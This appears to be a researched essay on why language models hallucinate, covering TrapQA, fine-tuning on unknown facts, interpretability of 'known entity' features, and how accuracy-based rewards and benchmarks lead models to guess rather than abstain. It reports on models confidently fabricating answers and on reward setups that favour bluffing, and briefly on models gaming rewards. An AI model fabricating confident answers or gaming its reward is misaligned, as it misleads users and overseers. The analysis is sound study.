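Kalai and colleagues' theory also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider how such a model would complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". In both cases the model has only "out of" to go on, so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Current models can use much more of the preceding text, but they can still fail to use information they have.

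The choice between Fermi and Einstein comes from TrapQA, a test for such failures. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names, and used software to find the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. One description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it adds that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which leaves only Witten.

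Models answered each of the 2,925 questions in two versions. One gave only the two names, so the model had to rely on memory, and the other also included both profiles. In separate conversations, the model answered two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, in this case whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. Web search was off throughout. The last two columns of the table split the names-only questions by whether the model got both yes-or-no questions right.

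| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Errors when both facts known | Errors when at least one missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
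| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 37.2% |

Missing facts clearly matter. Every model had a higher error rate when it got at least one of the facts wrong, and for Claude with high reasoning the rate was 11 times as high. But models often made errors even when they knew both facts. Of the 699 errors Claude made with low reasoning, 424 (61%) were in cases where it had answered both yes-or-no questions correctly. Across the eight configurations, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. Reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, as we would expect if they had the facts but weren't comparing them.

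The yes-or-no questions are a generous test of knowledge, however. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time, so some of the "known" facts were probably lucky guesses. A model that knows nothing can also get one right by answering "no" to both, because the right answer is always "yes" for one scientist and "no" for the other. Complete ignorance may therefore explain more errors than Hu and colleagues conclude. They stress that the model got both questions wrong in at most 5.5% of errors, but it is fairer to count the errors in which it got at least one wrong. On that count, missing knowledge may have played a part in 20% to 64% of errors, depending on the model.

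TrapQA also can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues chose scientists who are easy to confuse and made the model pick one of two names. The model couldn't abstain or invent a third person. They acknowledge that the test doesn't cover open questions, such as a request for Kalai's birthday, where a model makes something up because it lacks the fact. Gemini's low error rate is hard to interpret because Gemini helped write the questions.

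Hu and colleagues argue that a common association in the training text can overpower a less common one that the question calls for. They support this with a theorem, but it assumes that once the model has narrowed the choice to two candidates, the rest of the question doesn't change their relative weight. Much of the result follows from that assumption, because the rest of the question contains the deciding fact. They also couldn't inspect the training text of these commercial models to see which associations were common.

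Hu and colleagues measured each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of the explanation, that models pick the more famous scientist. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning erred in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Errors were also less common when at least one of the two candidates was among the most famous 1%. This fits the missing-facts explanation rather well, since models are trained on more text about famous people and so can rule them out more easily.

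A second part of TrapQA requires no obscure knowledge. One of its inspirations was a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors are poor decisions rather than fabrications, but retrieving more documents would hardly help prevent them.

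Kim and colleagues' rephrasing experiment is more direct evidence about fabrications in the strict sense, because models could answer many of the questions they had first got wrong once those questions were reworded.

Errors on known facts are hard to catch by comparing a model's sampled answers. When a small Llama model answered the scientist questions, semantic entropy, which relies on such comparisons, scored 0.53, barely better than chance. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99, nearly perfect. The documents that prevent these errors can therefore also be used to detect them.

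The profiles also suggest that retrieval can prevent errors even when a model already knows the facts. Claude with low reasoning made 424 errors despite seeming to know both facts. When it was given the facts, it made only five errors in total, so supplying them must have fixed at least 419 of the 424. Having the facts on the page apparently spared the model from recalling and comparing them. If fabrications fall after a company adds search to its chatbot, that doesn't show the model lacked the facts, because it may have known many of them already.

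## Does training teach models to answer when they do not know?

A model that never learned a person's birthday could answer "I don't know." In April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a talk at Berkeley that a common kind of post-training teaches models to make up an answer instead. If he is right, developers will have to change how they train models to answer, not just supply more facts.

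### Learning to imitate answers

Post-training often starts with imitation. People write good answers to a set of questions, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning or "behavior cloning".

The Decoder, a technology news site that reported the talk, gives two of Schulman's examples. In the first, the model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of *Star Wars*. This fact probably appeared in its pretraining text, so the model learns to give an answer it already has. In the second, the model is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the film never appeared in the pretraining text, the model has no basis for this answer, even though it is correct. The model can then learn from the example to supply a likely title whenever someone asks for one.

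Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considers a model trained to give an answer it doesn't know, such as "Solo". The model could memorise the answer, which would do no harm but wouldn't help with other questions. Developers want it to generalise from the examples, though, and generalising from this one would teach it to make things up. The people who write the answers can't easily leave such examples out, because they don't know which facts the model has.

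Leo Gao of OpenAI had made a broader version of the argument in December 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely needs a calculator. A model that imitates this person will use one just as rarely, even if its own arithmetic is poor, and will act on its guesses as confidently as the person acts on real results. A model better at arithmetic than the person will use the calculator more than it needs to.

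The same problem arises when a small model imitates a larger one. Schulman predicted that models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to fabricate more, since they know fewer facts than ChatGPT. Goldberg added that they might copy its refusals and decline questions they could have answered.

The argument covers only questions that a model answers from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a supplied text, which contains the facts, or to writing a story, where invention is welcome. Goldberg thought that the argument "provably holds" within these limits, but experiments would have to show whether real models generalise in this way.

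### What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

The best-known experiment is in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). It used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is.

The researchers first tested which facts the model could recall. They put each question to it in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. For each prompt, they took one answer at temperature zero and 16 at a temperature of 0.5, which made 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right, and about 36% of the facts fell into this group. For another 24% of the facts, all ten answers at temperature zero were right.

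They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on questions held out of training peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the set. If training stopped there, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped.

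The damage is easiest to see in the versions that trained on only one kind of fact:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Overall accuracy, stopped early | Overall accuracy, 50 passes | Best-known facts, stopped early | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always right at temperature zero | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right at temperature zero | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
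| Right only in some random draws | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last two columns cover test questions that the original model had always answered correctly at temperature zero. After 50 training passes through facts it did not know, the model got nearly half of these questions wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple equation described the results well:

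accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half costs about 4 points. In the half-and-half version, accuracy did fall by about 4 points between the early stop and the fiftieth pass, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The harm also spread to seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers unsupported by its knowledge.

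That is a reasonable reading, but the half-and-half version answered every test question, so the experiment measured changes in its accuracy rather than how often it declined to answer. Long training on unfamiliar facts might instead have damaged the model's memory. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) supports a similar explanation. After a model learned new facts, the words of those answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so the model may have produced them in place of the right ones.

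Another study in the same summary, by Kang and colleagues (2024), fits Schulman's argument better. When a fine-tuned model couldn't answer a question, its reply resembled the replies paired with unfamiliar questions in its training set. If those replies were specific names and dates, the model would give a specific name or date.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions. Before extra training, it abstained on an average of 15% of questions and got 53% wrong. After they trained it to imitate correct answers, it never abstained and got 75% wrong. Schulman predicted this pattern, but training on facts the model didn't know need not be the cause. None of the training examples said "I don't know", so the model could have stopped saying it even if it had already known every answer.

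Stopping training early, or removing the unknown facts from the training set, takes little effort, and Gekhman and colleagues found that either step avoided most of the damage. They report that Meta used the same idea for Llama 3 by matching its fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. The clearest test so far used short questions and one model, and the idea is harder to apply to long answers, which may contain dozens of facts.

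### Can a model tell what it knows?

Schulman's remedy was to have a model answer only when it knows the answer, which requires some internal sign of whether it does. He thought models have such a sign, at least for simple questions. Huyen (2023), who writes about machine learning, called this "a big claim".

There is decent evidence that training teaches models to answer when they do not know. GPT-4 was better calibrated before post-training than after it, so post-training seems to have made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right. Wei and colleagues found something similar in Llama. When they sampled several answers to each question and kept the most common one, the original model got more questions right and abstained more as the number of samples grew. After fine-tuning on correct answers alone, the model almost never abstained, however many samples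 they drew.

Knowledge also comes in degrees. Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM what kind of work Scott McGrew does. At temperature zero it gave answers such as "film director" and "actor", but random sampling sometimes produced the correct answer, "journalist". About 17% of the facts they tested were like this. It's hard to say whether the model "knows" such a fact or occasionally guesses it. After fine-tuning, it got at most 17% of these questions right, which suggests that luck played a large part.

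Asking a model to rate an answer is quicker than drawing 170 answers, but it was less reliable in an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. When they used the model's own ratings to pick out facts it didn't know, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more questions about those facts than when they used the 170 answers.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes patterns of internal activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affect whether it answers. One pattern is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" pattern suppresses the default. When the question is which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so the default stays active and Claude declines to answer.

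To test this account, Anthropic's researchers switched on the "known answer" pattern while asking Claude about Batkin. Claude then replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and got a fabrication. The work also shows that post-training can teach restraint, because the same model wrote "pickleball" when it continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the format of a conversation.

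The mechanism can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, the "known entity" patterns may still suppress the default. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the "known entity" patterns. When the researchers suppressed those patterns strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

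This could explain why, in the tests by Fan and colleagues, models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. An obscure real name may be just familiar enough to turn off the default refusal. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in the language, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

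Recognizing a subject also doesn't guarantee that a model's facts about it are correct. Ferrando and colleagues had found similar patterns in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extends the work beyond English. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and altering its recognition patterns affected this false claim in the same way as true ones. A recognition signal can therefore stop a model from inventing facts about unfamiliar subjects, but it won't catch mistakes about famous ones.

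Models can also answer wrongly when they have the facts. Many of the errors on Hu and colleagues' scientist questions came from models that could state the relevant facts separately. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Still, models seem to have a usable, if imperfect, sign of what they know. Whether they act on it depends partly on what later training rewards.

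### How rewards can favour guessing

After imitation, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model write its own answers and reward the better ones. Both Gao and Schulman expected this to help, because a model that guesses confidently will sometimes be caught and lose reward. Schulman thought imitation would teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning would teach it when to do so.

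That depends on the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. Huyen gives the quantity that its training minimises for each comparison:

−log *σ*(*s*_w − *s*_l)

Here *s*_w is the score of the winning answer, *s*_l is the score of the losing one, and *σ* converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes the winner's score above the loser's. But the comparison doesn't record why an answer lost or how bad it was. Losing because of a clumsy sentence and losing because of an invented birthday both count as one loss. Schulman thought such comparisons were too crude to teach a model exactly when to hold back, and suggested punishing fabrication more heavily.

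The people comparing answers may also miss fabrications because they often lack the information to check a claim. So the reward depends, as Schulman put it, on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Suppose a model gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June in one answer and admits that it doesn't know in the other. A rater who can't look up the date may well prefer the answer that seems to address the question. In a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), Schulman described the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can move the result further from what people want.

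Results from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, seemed to contradict Schulman's hopes. Huyen points out that the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback hallucinated more than the version trained only by imitation, though raters preferred it overall. Commenters on Goldberg's essay added that the imitation-trained version hallucinated less than the base model.

One commenter replied that imitation beat human feedback only in the largest model. More importantly, the InstructGPT paper counted hallucinations in tasks such as summarising, where the model has a text to work from, while Schulman's argument is about answering from memory. The results therefore don't refute his argument, but they do show that people can prefer a model that makes more things up.

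For mathematics and factual questions, developers can replace human raters with an automatic check of the final answer. This removes the advantage of sounding convincing but can create a stronger incentive to guess. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including abstaining, scores −1, even a blind guess has a slightly higher expected score than abstaining, as it does under accuracy scoring. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with this reward, and its abstentions quickly fell to nearly zero.

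In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found a similar loss in mathematics. They wrote problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could make models more than 80% less likely to decline to answer them. These errors differ somewhat from invented facts, because a model could spot the missing information by reasoning. But the result shows that training on solvable problems can make a model answer unsolvable ones.

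Rewards of this kind may also have contributed to a widely reported step backwards at OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI published test results for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, alongside those for the older reasoning model o1. One test, PersonQA, asks about people using publicly available facts. The last column below is the remainder after right and wrong answers:

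| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, because smaller models know less. Size can't explain the result for o3, which got more questions right than o1 but also twice as many wrong. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and that more research was needed to find the cause. Compared with o1, o3's share of unanswered questions was 29 percentage points lower, its share of right answers was 12 points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. A reward that counts only right answers would favour this change.

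This comparison is only suggestive, since o1 also went through reinforcement learning and the models differ in other ways. The gap was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 51% of questions wrong and o1 got 44% wrong. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The experiments by Wei and Shi and their colleagues are better evidence that rewards can stop models from abstaining, because they compared the same models before and after training.

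### Training a model to abstain

The most direct remedy is to put "I don't know" in the training examples. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown question in their half-and-half set with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%. Further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers it gave, though it answered slightly fewer questions.

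This method depends on finding out what each model knows, and a label that suits one model may be wrong for another. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label when none of them was right. The results were uneven. After training, Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, was much too cautious, abstaining on 79% of questions and getting only 10% right, down from 23%.

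Their main proposal was a reward with three outcomes:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Right | +1 |
| Abstains | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 |

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, only when *p* is more than one half. A blind guess at Kalai's birthday would get about −0.99 on average, so the model would do better to abstain. Developers who want a more cautious model could increase the penalty. With −3 for a wrong answer, answering would be better than abstaining only when *p* is above 75%.

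The training method, called GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and compares their rewards:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

where *rᵢ* is the reward for reply *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes replies with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Their rewards are 0 and −1, so their values of *A* are +1 and −1, and the model learns to abstain. If the reward had only two outcomes, both replies would get −1 and the model would learn nothing from the difference between them.

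When a group contains one abstention and one right answer, the same rule makes abstention less likely. In a larger group, it makes abstention more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The developers therefore don't need to label in advance what the model knows, because training gets that information from the model's own right and wrong answers.

These are the average results for Llama on the four sets of questions, without any documents to consult:

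| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward with two outcomes | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward with three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-outcome reward cut wrong answers by more than half compared with the original model, while right answers fell by about one point. The two-outcome reward is a fairer comparison because it shows how many questions the model could learn to get right. Compared with that, the three-outcome reward produced nearly 6 points fewer right answers and 43 points fewer wrong ones. Qwen's right answers fell further, from 29% under the two-outcome reward to 19% under the three-outcome reward, where it abstained on 69% of questions.

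Giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones was more attractive when Llama had search documents. With them, the three-outcome reward raised its right answers from 38% to 44% and cut its wrong ones from 54% to 19%, although it still abstained on 37% of questions. With the two-outcome reward, Llama got 52% right and 48% wrong.

Even after training with three outcomes, the model's estimates of its chances of being right remained imperfect. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Llama without documents declined three-quarters of the questions, but it still got 16% of all questions wrong and only 8% right. It was overconfident about the questions it answered, since a model that estimated its chances well would answer only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

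Reinforcement learning can reward abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. Goldberg anticipated this in 2023 and suggested first teaching the model to say "I don't know" by imitation, then using a reward much like the one Wei and colleagues later tested. In mathematics, changing the training questions may be enough. When Shi and colleagues made 10% of the problems unanswerable, models recovered much of their tendency to decline to answer, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

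Long answers are harder to reward. Schulman observed that they usually mix true and false statements, and that a program of 100 lines may contain a single mistake. A single score for the whole reply doesn't identify which sentence the model should have left out, and a model that abstained from the entire task would be useless.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model could state how sure it is. The Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions, offers a way to reward this. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The reward could be

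*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. If it named Kalai's birthday at random and claimed to be certain, it would earn about −0.99, the same as under the three-outcome reward. If it gave the same date with 0.3% confidence, it would earn roughly zero. The date would still almost certainly be wrong, but the stated confidence would clearly warn the reader, and a product could hide any answer below a chosen confidence level.

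This reward avoids a fixed cutoff, which is useful because a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. However, it can't give a model better information about its own knowledge. Gao also warned that models may find unintended ways to earn any reward. Developers commonly limit this by penalising a model for moving far from its starting point, but the usual penalty discourages better calibration as much as any other change. Gao proposed a penalty that would be small for changes to calibration and large for all other changes.

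Developers can produce models that decline to answer more often, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI says that under its published rules for model behavior, admitting uncertainty is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong.

A model trained to hold back when it is unsure may still look worse when scored on accuracy. For example, accuracy scoring would rank the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained with a reward that distinguished two outcomes above the one they trained with a reward that distinguished three.

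## Do benchmarks reward guessing, and does changing the scoring help?

Developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests whose scores they cite when they release a new model. Most benchmarks use accuracy scoring, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why fabrication survives post-training. A developer who trains a model to decline to answer when it is unsure can expect it to score lower than a rival that guesses.

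"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge. When unsure, Model A says "I don't know" and Model B guesses. Suppose both take a test of 1,000 four-option questions and know 500 of the answers. A scores 500. B guesses on the rest, gets about 125 right by luck and scores about 625. B also gives about 375 wrong answers that A avoided, but they don't affect its score.

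The advantage is much smaller when there are no options to choose from. If the 500 unknown answers were birthdays, blind guessing would add only one or two points, but it could never subtract any. Kalai and colleagues prove that when abstentions and wrong answers both earn nothing, abstaining is never a test-taker's best choice, whatever it believes about the possible answers. Under this scoring, even a model with web search loses nothing by guessing when the search turns up no clear answer.

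### What a penalty changes

Take a model that is 30% sure of an answer. With no penalty for errors, answering earns it 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer costs one point, the average is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model would do better to abstain and earn zero. If a wrong answer costs three points, the average falls to −1.8. Surer models can afford larger penalties:

| Model's confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
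|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

In general, a model with confidence *p* facing a penalty *k* earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average by answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the people who run the test should therefore set the penalty at

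*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The September 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from about 67%.

School examiners have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues mention India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Hallucination researchers have used them too. Kalai and colleagues add two recommendations about how to use them.

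Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for errors. A model can't adjust its caution to an unstated penalty, and the level of caution that suits one penalty will be wrong for another. With a stated threshold, one model can do best at every setting by answering only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. They call this "behavioral calibration". It is fairly easy to check, because a model told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure should be right on at least 90% of the questions it answers.

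They also want these penalties in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, because they think a separate hallucination test has too little influence. They contrast teaching a model to abstain with correcting a milder bad habit, opening too many replies with "Certainly". One test can correct that habit because a model doesn't lose points on other tests when it drops the word, but a model that learns to say "I don't know" loses points on nearly every other test.

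OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On accuracy, o4-mini leads by 24% to 22%. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Under that rule, either model would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question, which would score zero.

### Ten popular benchmarks

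Kalai and colleagues looked up how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know":

| What the model has to do | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Choose from a list, or in some cases give a short answer | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Solve a mathematics problem | MATH, Omni-MATH |
| Follow instructions that software can check | IFEval |
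| Repair software so that it passes tests | SWE-bench |

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10, so a model can get some credit for abstaining. But judging by its marking guide, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing a hallucination. Language models also grade MATH, Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds right, which would slightly increase the advantage of bluffing further.

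The survey supports the claim that accuracy scoring is normal, though ten benchmarks is a small sample. How these tests would lead a model to invent a birthday is less clear. Most of them test reasoning, mathematics, code or following instructions, where a typical error is a failed attempt rather than a made-up fact. The explanation works only if a habit of guessing learned on such tasks carries over to questions about people, places and dates. Shi, Zhao and Song found some carry-over within mathematics, from solvable problems to unsolvable ones. It is reasonable to suspect that the habit also carries over from mathematics to biography, but this has not been established.

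Benchmarks that measured fabrication existed before the preprint, but few people used them. Kalai and colleagues quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which says that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

### The experiment in *Nature*

The preprint contained no experiment on scoring, but the version that *Nature* published in April 2026 added one. It put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models with different instructions about when to abstain, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT in March 2026.

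The researchers first chose a simple remedy for fabrication, a consistency check, so that they could see how different scoring rules would treat it. A model answers the same question twice and judges whether its answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they do and "I don't know" otherwise. This method is related to semantic entropy but takes less computation because it needs only two samples.

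The check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, as it was bound to, because it withholds some right answers and never adds new ones. Suppose a model's two answers disagree on ten questions, and the first answer was right on three of them. Under accuracy scoring, the model loses three points by withholding its answers. If each wrong answer carries a 1-point penalty, the model also avoids losing seven points, for a net gain of four. With a 3-point penalty, the net gain is 18.

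The researchers then used what they call an "open rubric", which states the marking scheme in the instructions, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. All four models abstained more when the instructions offered credit for abstaining. The consistency check raised the models' scores under the open rubric but lowered them under ordinary accuracy scoring. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a remedy that works.

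The experiment is useful evidence about incentives. It also shows that these models could act on their doubts without retraining, as the two smaller models tested by Kim and colleagues did when invited to say "I don't know". But it doesn't show that accuracy scoring caused the errors, because the researchers changed the instructions and marking for four models that had already been trained. Testing this would require training the same base model twice, once to do well on accuracy benchmarks and once to do well on benchmarks that penalise wrong answers.

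Wei and colleagues compared two rewards for Llama and found that the scoring rule used as the training reward clearly affects how much a model fabricates. Their comparison doesn't establish whether published benchmarks influence which reward developers choose, and outsiders rarely see how companies make that decision. A developer might reward accuracy to rank higher on a leaderboard, or simply because a program can easily check whether an answer is right.

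### How the claim changed in the telling

Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that models hallucinate because training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". They are more careful in a post published on OpenAI's website the next day, where they write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and that hallucinations persist "partly" because evaluations set the wrong incentives. On this account, training makes the model guess, and benchmarks discourage developers from changing the training.

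The title also became narrower. The preprint was called "Why Language Models Hallucinate", which implies a complete explanation. The journal version is called "Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations", according to a Georgia Tech notice about one of the university's instructors. The new title names one incentive, and the new experiment supports that narrower claim much better than it would have supported the old title.

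That instructor, Santosh Vempala, is one of Kalai's co-authors and went somewhat further than the post in a December 2025 talk. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" but said that all current evaluations penalize abstentions and errors equally. But the paper counted one exception among the ten evaluations it examined, and tests such as SimpleQA already recorded abstentions separately.

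Others exaggerated the claim more. Digital Watch's *OpenAI study links AI hallucinations to flawed testing incentives* mentions pretraining but identifies accuracy-based testing as the "real problem". This neglects half of the theory, since Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin of the errors to pretraining.

Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* applies the *Nature* paper to an OpenAI model released two days after it. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. The article calls this result "structurally inevitable" and calculates that the model gave 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one.

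Both statements are mistaken. An incentive makes an outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and other companies facing the same benchmarks had released models with much lower rates. The arithmetic is also based on a misreading of the rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5.5 did not get the right answer on 43% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37% of the whole test. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

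The same article argues that coding tests already penalise bluffing, because faulty code fails. But on SWE-bench a faulty repair scores zero, the same as no repair, and this is the rule that Kalai and colleagues object to.

### Objections

In *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, Russ Abbott rejects the remedy of penalising confident errors and finds it surprising that OpenAI's researchers would even consider it. He thinks it rests on a mistake about what language models are for. He argues that developers train them to produce fluent language from text with no labels for true and false. In his view, expecting such a model to know which of its statements are valid is like expecting a 3D printer to know whether the objects it makes will serve their purpose.

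This is close to how Kalai and colleagues describe pretraining, but it is much weaker as an objection to the remedy, because developers don't stop after pretraining. Unlike a printer, which never gets feedback on whether its objects work, a model in post-training can get feedback on whether its answers are right. Anthropic's experiments on Claude suggest that models end up with some ability to tell what they know, whatever the original purpose of the training. Rewards like those Wei and colleagues used can strengthen or weaken the effect of that ability.

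A better objection is that a model can't admit ignorance it isn't aware of. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an otherwise sympathetic review, makes this point with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate because "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the riddle is changed so that the mother dies, the surgeon is the father, yet models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. They have seen the original so often that they confidently answer it instead of the new version.

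The table of penalties shows why better scoring wouldn't help much here. If a model is 95% sure of an answer, giving it still raises the model's expected score, even when a mistake loses nine points. A large enough penalty would eventually make a model less confident on questions of a kind it often gets wrong, but only if the test included such questions. Stated penalties work best on errors like the false birthday, where the model's own probabilities already show that it is guessing.

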